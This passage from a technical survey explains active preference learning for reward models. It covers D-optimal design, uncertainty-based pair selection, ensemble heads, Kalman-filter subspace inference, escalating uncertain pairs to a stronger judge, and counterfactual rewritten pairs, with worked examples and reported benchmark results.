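A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible weights, and statisticians call the batch with the largest determinant D-optimal. The determinant is zero when there are fewer pairs than features, so one version adds a term for the prior and another adds the information from earlier answers.

Suppose earlier answers gave information of 25 about one weight and 1 about another, so the determinant is 25. The program can add one of three pairs.

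| Pair | Feature difference | p | p(1 − p) | New determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 25.3 |
| Y | (0, 1) | 0.80 | 0.16 | 29.0 |
| Z | (0, 3) | 0.985 | 0.015 | 28.4 |

D-optimal design picks Y. Entropy sampling picks X because its answer is the least predictable, although earlier answers have determined the corresponding weight quite well. Selecting for the largest reward gap gives Z.

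Checking every possible batch would take far too long. Shen and colleagues instead calculate how much each pair contributes to the determinant of the whole pool's information matrix, M, and take the pairs that contribute most. This is equivalent to ranking pairs by p(1 − p) dᵀM⁻¹d. The method takes little compute, but two identical pairs get the same score, so a batch can contain near-duplicates. After labelling, the program retrains the reward model on all the answers and repeats the process.

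The researchers compared eight scoring rules on two datasets, using three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They report that two experimental-design rules performed best and were very stable across settings. Comparing answers to different prompts made labelling even more efficient, but it can require people to choose between answers that are hard to compare, such as a good poem and a good medical answer.

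### Asking only about undecided pairs

D-optimal design keeps refining weights even when every plausible value gives the same winner. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, propose to ask about the pair with the largest value of

c√(dᵀI(ŵ)⁻¹d) − |ŵ · d|

The first term is half the width of the confidence interval for the reward difference, and the second is the estimated size of that difference. If the interval for one pair runs from 2 to 6, the score is 2 − 4 = −2, and the winner is clear despite the wide interval. If another pair's interval runs from −0.5 to 0.7, the score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the program selects that pair for human feedback.

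Earlier guarantees for active preference learning covered only the worst case. Zhao and Jun prove a bound on the number of labels that depends on the problem at hand, mainly through

ρ = min over λ of max over d of dᵀH(λ)⁻¹d / (w · d)²

where λ divides the labels among the pairs and H(λ) is the resulting information per label. Halving the true reward difference of the hardest pair can therefore quadruple the number of labels. They also prove a lower bound for any method that ranks every pair correctly with high probability. If no true reward difference exceeds 4, ρ is at most about seven times the corresponding quantity in that lower bound. The full guarantee also contains logarithmic factors and further terms.

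Suppose there are 100 pairs and each tests a separate feature. In 99 of them the reward difference is 1, and in the last it is 0.1. A rule that spreads labels evenly needs a number of labels proportional to 100/0.1² = 10,000, while the greedy rule above needs a number proportional to 100 + 1/0.1² = 200, ignoring logarithms.

The general guarantee applies to a different, slower algorithm. This algorithm repeats all its main questions at the end because the theory requires a final set of questions that doesn't depend on the answers.

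Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on HH-RLHF, using a linear reward on frozen embeddings from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and batches of 50 labels. Over 50 random splits of the data, rewards learned with the greedy rule predicted held-out choices better on average than those learned with random selection, D-optimal design and three other rules. D-optimal design started well but then stalled, while picking the comparisons with the smallest predicted reward gap started slowly and caught up. Zhao and Jun also used the learned rewards to pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two other reward models gave higher scores to the answers picked with the greedy rule. Its lead over D-optimal design was small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

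Misranking a nearly tied pair does little harm, so counting correctly ranked pairs may overstate the benefit of this rule. Large errors on unusual answers do more harm in training. Zhao and Jun do not determine how the accuracy of a reward model affects the language model trained with it.

### An ensemble of small heads

Another way to estimate uncertainty is to train several small networks, called heads, on the same frozen embedding and measure how much their scores differ. The large network runs only once per answer, so extra heads cost little. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, use such an ensemble to build preference datasets:

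1. Thirty open language models from 12 families answer each prompt.
2. The heads score every answer, which gives a mean r and a standard deviation s.
3. A selection rule picks two of the thirty answers.
4. A language model acts as judge and scores both from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness. The answer with the higher average wins.
5. The program updates the heads with the new comparisons and the earlier ones.

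The selection rules use an upper bound r + βs and a lower bound r − βs for each answer. InfoMax picks the pair whose winner is most uncertain. DeltaUCB, which Melikidze and colleagues introduce, picks the pair with the largest optimistic gap, meaning the upper bound of one answer minus the lower bound of the other. With β at 1, the two rules can disagree:

| Answer | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Upper bound |
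|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| C | −1.0 | 0.3 | −1.3 | −0.7 |

InfoMax picks A and B because the probability that A wins could be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.85. DeltaUCB picks B and C, whose optimistic gap is 4.1. Another new rule, DRTS, also favors large gaps but uses random draws from the estimated rewards.

To compare the rules, the researchers trained two models on each resulting dataset of about 60,000 comparisons. They trained an ordinary reward model and tested it on RewardBench 2. They also trained a language model by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, and tested it on four benchmarks of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general quality. The table gives the improvement over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

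| Selection rule | Reward model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| InfoMax | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.224 | +0.023 |
| DRTS | +0.312 | +0.127 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.339 | +0.120 |
| DeltaQwen | +0.100 | +0.137 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 for reward models and 0.008 for language models as noise. By that standard, InfoMax was no better than random selection for reward modelling and worse for DPO. Double Thompson sampling is designed to find the best answers, so it often paired two good ones, and it did worse than random selection for both reward modelling and DPO. DeltaQwen always pairs an answer from a large Qwen model with one from a small Qwen model, on the assumption that the large model's answer is better. That worked well for DPO but poorly for reward models, probably because the comparisons were too similar.

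How many labels were saved also depended on what the data was used to train. For DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better results than 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed about 40,000 comparisons to match training on the complete dataset without active selection. The labels came from a language model, so these figures may not hold for human annotators. The method also needs thirty answers per prompt, which makes sense only when labels cost much more than generated text.

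### Filtering in a subspace

Fixing the embedding is not the only way to keep the calculation small. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, let all the layers change, but only in a limited number of directions. They write the network's parameters as

θ = Az + θ₀

Here θ₀ comes from training on a small warm-up set. The matrix A contains the main directions in which the parameters moved during that training, and z is a list of 200 coordinates. For a network with 5,000 parameters, the full covariance matrix would have 25 million entries, while the one for z has only 40,000.

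Their method, PreferenceEKF, describes the uncertainty about z by a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. It updates both after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. Let p be the predicted probability of "A", H its slope with respect to z, and V the assumed noise. If y is 1 for "A" and 0 for "B", the core of the update is

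K = ΣHᵀ / (HΣHᵀ + V)

μ ← μ + K(y − p)

Σ ← Σ − KHΣ

Suppose z has one coordinate, with μ = 0, Σ = 1, p = 0.5, H = 0.5 and V = 0.25. Then K is 1, and an answer of "A" moves the mean to 0.5 and halves the variance. The new mean and variance are approximate because the filter treats p as linear in z near μ.

To choose a question, the program draws 100 values of z, turns each into a full network and computes the information gain of every candidate pair. The update uses only the newest answer, whereas an ensemble has to retrain on all the earlier ones. In the experiments, this update made PreferenceEKF about 5 times faster than an ensemble of five networks and over 40 times faster than sampling the last layer's weights by Markov chain Monte Carlo.

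Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 simulated control tasks, including running, twirling a pen and finding a way through a maze. Each method received 60 noisy answers that a formula generated from the true reward. On average across the tasks, PreferenceEKF predicted new answers at least as well as the ensemble and three other methods. Policies trained on the learned rewards performed about equally well for all the active methods, so the better predictions did not clearly improve the policies.

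None of the methods predicted well when the labels came from many real annotators. The researchers attribute this to differences in what the annotators wanted, which a single Gaussian can't represent. Most of the tests used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach would work for reward models built on large language models.

### When random selection does as well

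In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) found almost no benefit from active selection in online DPO, where the language model generates new answers for comparison throughout its training. Their active method picked the prompts with the most varied answers and then the answer pairs with the largest estimated reward gap. They tested it on helpfulness, harmlessness and general instructions, with four language models of up to 7 billion parameters and several automated judges.

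With Qwen3-1.7B, active selection had no significant advantage over random selection, and with GPT-5-mini as judge it did worse. It also took about 20 times as long per round. Active selection helped when training was unstable. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness on random pairs, some runs collapsed, which lowered its average score on general benchmarks by 9.6 or 12.4 points, depending on the judge. With active selection, the average changed by less than half a point.

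| Study | What learns from the labels | Candidate pairs | Active against random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Jun | Linear reward on a frozen embedding | Stored pairs from HH-RLHF | Better |
| Zhou and Biyik | Small reward network, 60 labels | Stretches of simulated movement | As good or better with information gain |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Reward model or language model | Answers from 30 language models | Better when the rule seeks large gaps |
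| Oh and colleagues | Language model | Answers from the model in training | No reliable gain |

The pool of candidate answers probably explains much of the difference. Oh and colleagues also favored large gaps, as DeltaUCB does, but their answers all came from one model at one stage of training and were probably of similar quality. Thirty models of very different sizes produce both excellent and terrible answers, so a selection rule can find pairs with larger gaps. Oh and colleagues add that pretrained language models need little steering, so nearly any relevant pairs will do. *ActiveDPO* (2025) likewise reports that selection methods perform more alike with larger models, and predicts the same for very noisy data.

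The scoring rule also matters. Zhou and Biyik's experiments compared information gain, disagreement and entropy. Only with information gain was active selection at least as good as random selection for all five ways of estimating uncertainty.

These studies also recommend different pairs. Zhao and Jun choose near ties, while Melikidze and colleagues choose pairs with a clear winner. Near ties make sense when the features are fixed and only the boundary remains to be learned. A network that is still learning its features may gain more from pairs with a clear winner, which also produce fewer wrong labels. No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so this explanation is tentative.

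Researchers have also criticized selecting for large gaps. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that improving the chosen answers consistently helps. But high quality alone can't explain the results above, since Double Thompson sampling also found good answers and did worse than random. In *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that a pair with a large gap is useless for training if the language model has already learned that preference. Their method estimates how much a pair would change the current model and selects prompts before generating most of the answers. They report a threefold cut in computation with no loss of performance.

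### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

Uncertainty estimates are also useful after training. A language model that reasons before judging is more accurate than a reward model, which makes mistakes on unfamiliar answers, but it is also slower. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the reward model for most comparisons and sends only the uncertain ones to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

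Their reward model reads both answers together and predicts the difference in reward. They avoid scoring answers separately because adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the comparisons, so the comparisons can't determine that constant. For example, one head might score two answers 1 and 0, and another 5 and 4. Both heads give the same difference, but their scores for each answer differ by 4. The same problem can inflate the standard deviations in ActiveUltraFeedback, although it probably does less harm there because each selection is among answers to one prompt.

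For a pair with features φ, the uncertainty is

u = √(1 + λφᵀΣφ), where Σ⁻¹ = τI + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)φᵢφᵢᵀ

The sum is over the training pairs, so Σ⁻¹ is the Fisher information plus a prior term. The value of u is high for pairs unlike the training data, but not for near ties between familiar answers. This is sensible because a stronger judge could do little to resolve such a tie.

Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,766 preference pairs and tested it on the 2,985 pairs in RewardBench. The model alone was right 87.3 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 91.6 percent when they sent the most uncertain 42.5 percent of pairs to DeepSeek-R1, compared with 89.1 percent when they sent the same number of random pairs and 92.3 percent when they sent every pair. Uncertain pairs took longer to judge, but choosing them still gave higher accuracy for the same amount of time. In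 about 540 seconds, the system reached 90.6 percent with 719 uncertain pairs and 89.1 percent with 1,270 random ones.

The effect on training was smaller. A language model trained with the reward model alone won 28.1 percent of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test with open-ended questions. Sending 18.3 percent of the training comparisons to the judge raised this to 29.8 percent, while sending a similar number chosen at random raised it to 28.5 percent.

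### Confident about the wrong features

An ensemble of heads, D-optimal design and the greedy rule all measure uncertainty about the weights on a given embedding. If two answers differ in a way the embedding barely records, the difference d between their embeddings is close to zero. With a Gaussian prior of standard deviation σ on each weight, the standard deviation of the predicted reward difference can't exceed σ|d|. For σ = 1 and |d| = 0.05, that limit is 0.05, so the reward model predicts with little uncertainty that the person is nearly indifferent, even if one answer contains a dangerous error. The heads in an ensemble also tend to agree because they receive almost the same input for both answers, so none of the three methods gives the program a reason to ask about the pair.

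Xu and colleagues' results on RM-Bench, a set of 11,943 comparisons, partly test this. In the hard subset, the worse answer in each pair has the more attractive style. The first columns show accuracy in percent when 44.1 percent of all pairs are sent to the judge. The last column shows the share of the judge's advantage over the reward model that the system gained, with the share for randomly chosen pairs in brackets.

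| Subset | Reward model alone | Uncertain pairs to judge | Judge on every pair | Share of the advantage gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.2 | 93.6 | 94.0 | 94% (56%) |
| Normal | 72.0 | 86.9 | 91.3 | 77% (48%) |
| Hard | 44.9 | 65.3 | 78.9 | 60% (42%) |

The uncertainty estimate was least useful where the reward model made the most mistakes. On many hard pairs, the model seems to have been confidently wrong because it relied on style. The evidence is indirect, since Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the embedding instead of freezing it and did not report how many pairs from each subset they sent to the judge.

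Barreto and colleagues' finding about fixed features is more direct. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model to each user barely raised its accuracy. More answers would have made the refitted weights more certain without restoring the information the features had lost.

PreferenceEKF partly avoids this problem because its 200 coordinates can change the features as well as the final weights. But if the warm-up data never required a feature, the directions found in training may not include it. Zhou and Biyik also tried random directions, which do not depend on the warm-up data, and these worked as well or better once there were enough of them.

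An engineer can check whether a frozen embedding is missing a feature by training the whole network on the same labels. If the whole network predicts new comparisons much better than the frozen version, the embedding is probably missing one. The check works only if the labelled pairs vary the missing feature independently of the others.

### Pairs that differ in one attribute

Ordinary answers seldom vary in this way. Complete answers tend to be long, so the pool may contain few short, complete ones to select. The alternative is to write the missing pairs.

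*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method named Crome. A language model lists the attributes that should determine the quality of an answer to a given prompt, such as accuracy or completeness. It then rewrites an answer to make one of these attributes better or worse while leaving the rest unchanged. The version with more of the attribute counts as preferred.

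Crome also adds pairs that differ mainly in spurious features and labels them as ties. This does not require a list of the spurious features. For example, placing two answers under an unrelated question makes their accuracy irrelevant but preserves their differences in length and style. The loss for a tie is smallest when the two rewards are equal. FERL uses a similar loss for the ends of its feature traces.

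Suppose the features are completeness and length, with weights w₁ and w₂, and in every ordinary pair the better answer has one more unit of each. The predicted preferences then depend only on w₁ + w₂, so weights of (2, 0) and (0, 2) fit equally well. A pair rewritten to differ only in completeness, with difference (1, 0), gives evidence about w₁ alone. A pair that differs only in length, with difference (0, 1), and is labelled a tie pushes w₂ towards zero. If the network is still training, these pairs also help it learn features that distinguish completeness from length, which more ordinary pairs could not do.

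The researchers report that Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4 percent over standard baselines, with gains of up to 13.2 and 7.2 percent in particular categories. It also chose better answers from sets of candidates, and the improvement held as the number of candidates grew. Choosing among candidates is a milder test than reinforcement learning.

The method leaves the choice of features to the language model that writes the pairs. If that model leaves out an attribute people care about, no rewritten pair will isolate it, and a tie may teach the reward model to ignore it. Rewriting can also change more than intended. For example, adding a warning about bleeding makes an answer longer as well as safer. Asking people to label a sample of the rewritten pairs and ties would show how often they agree with the automatic labels.
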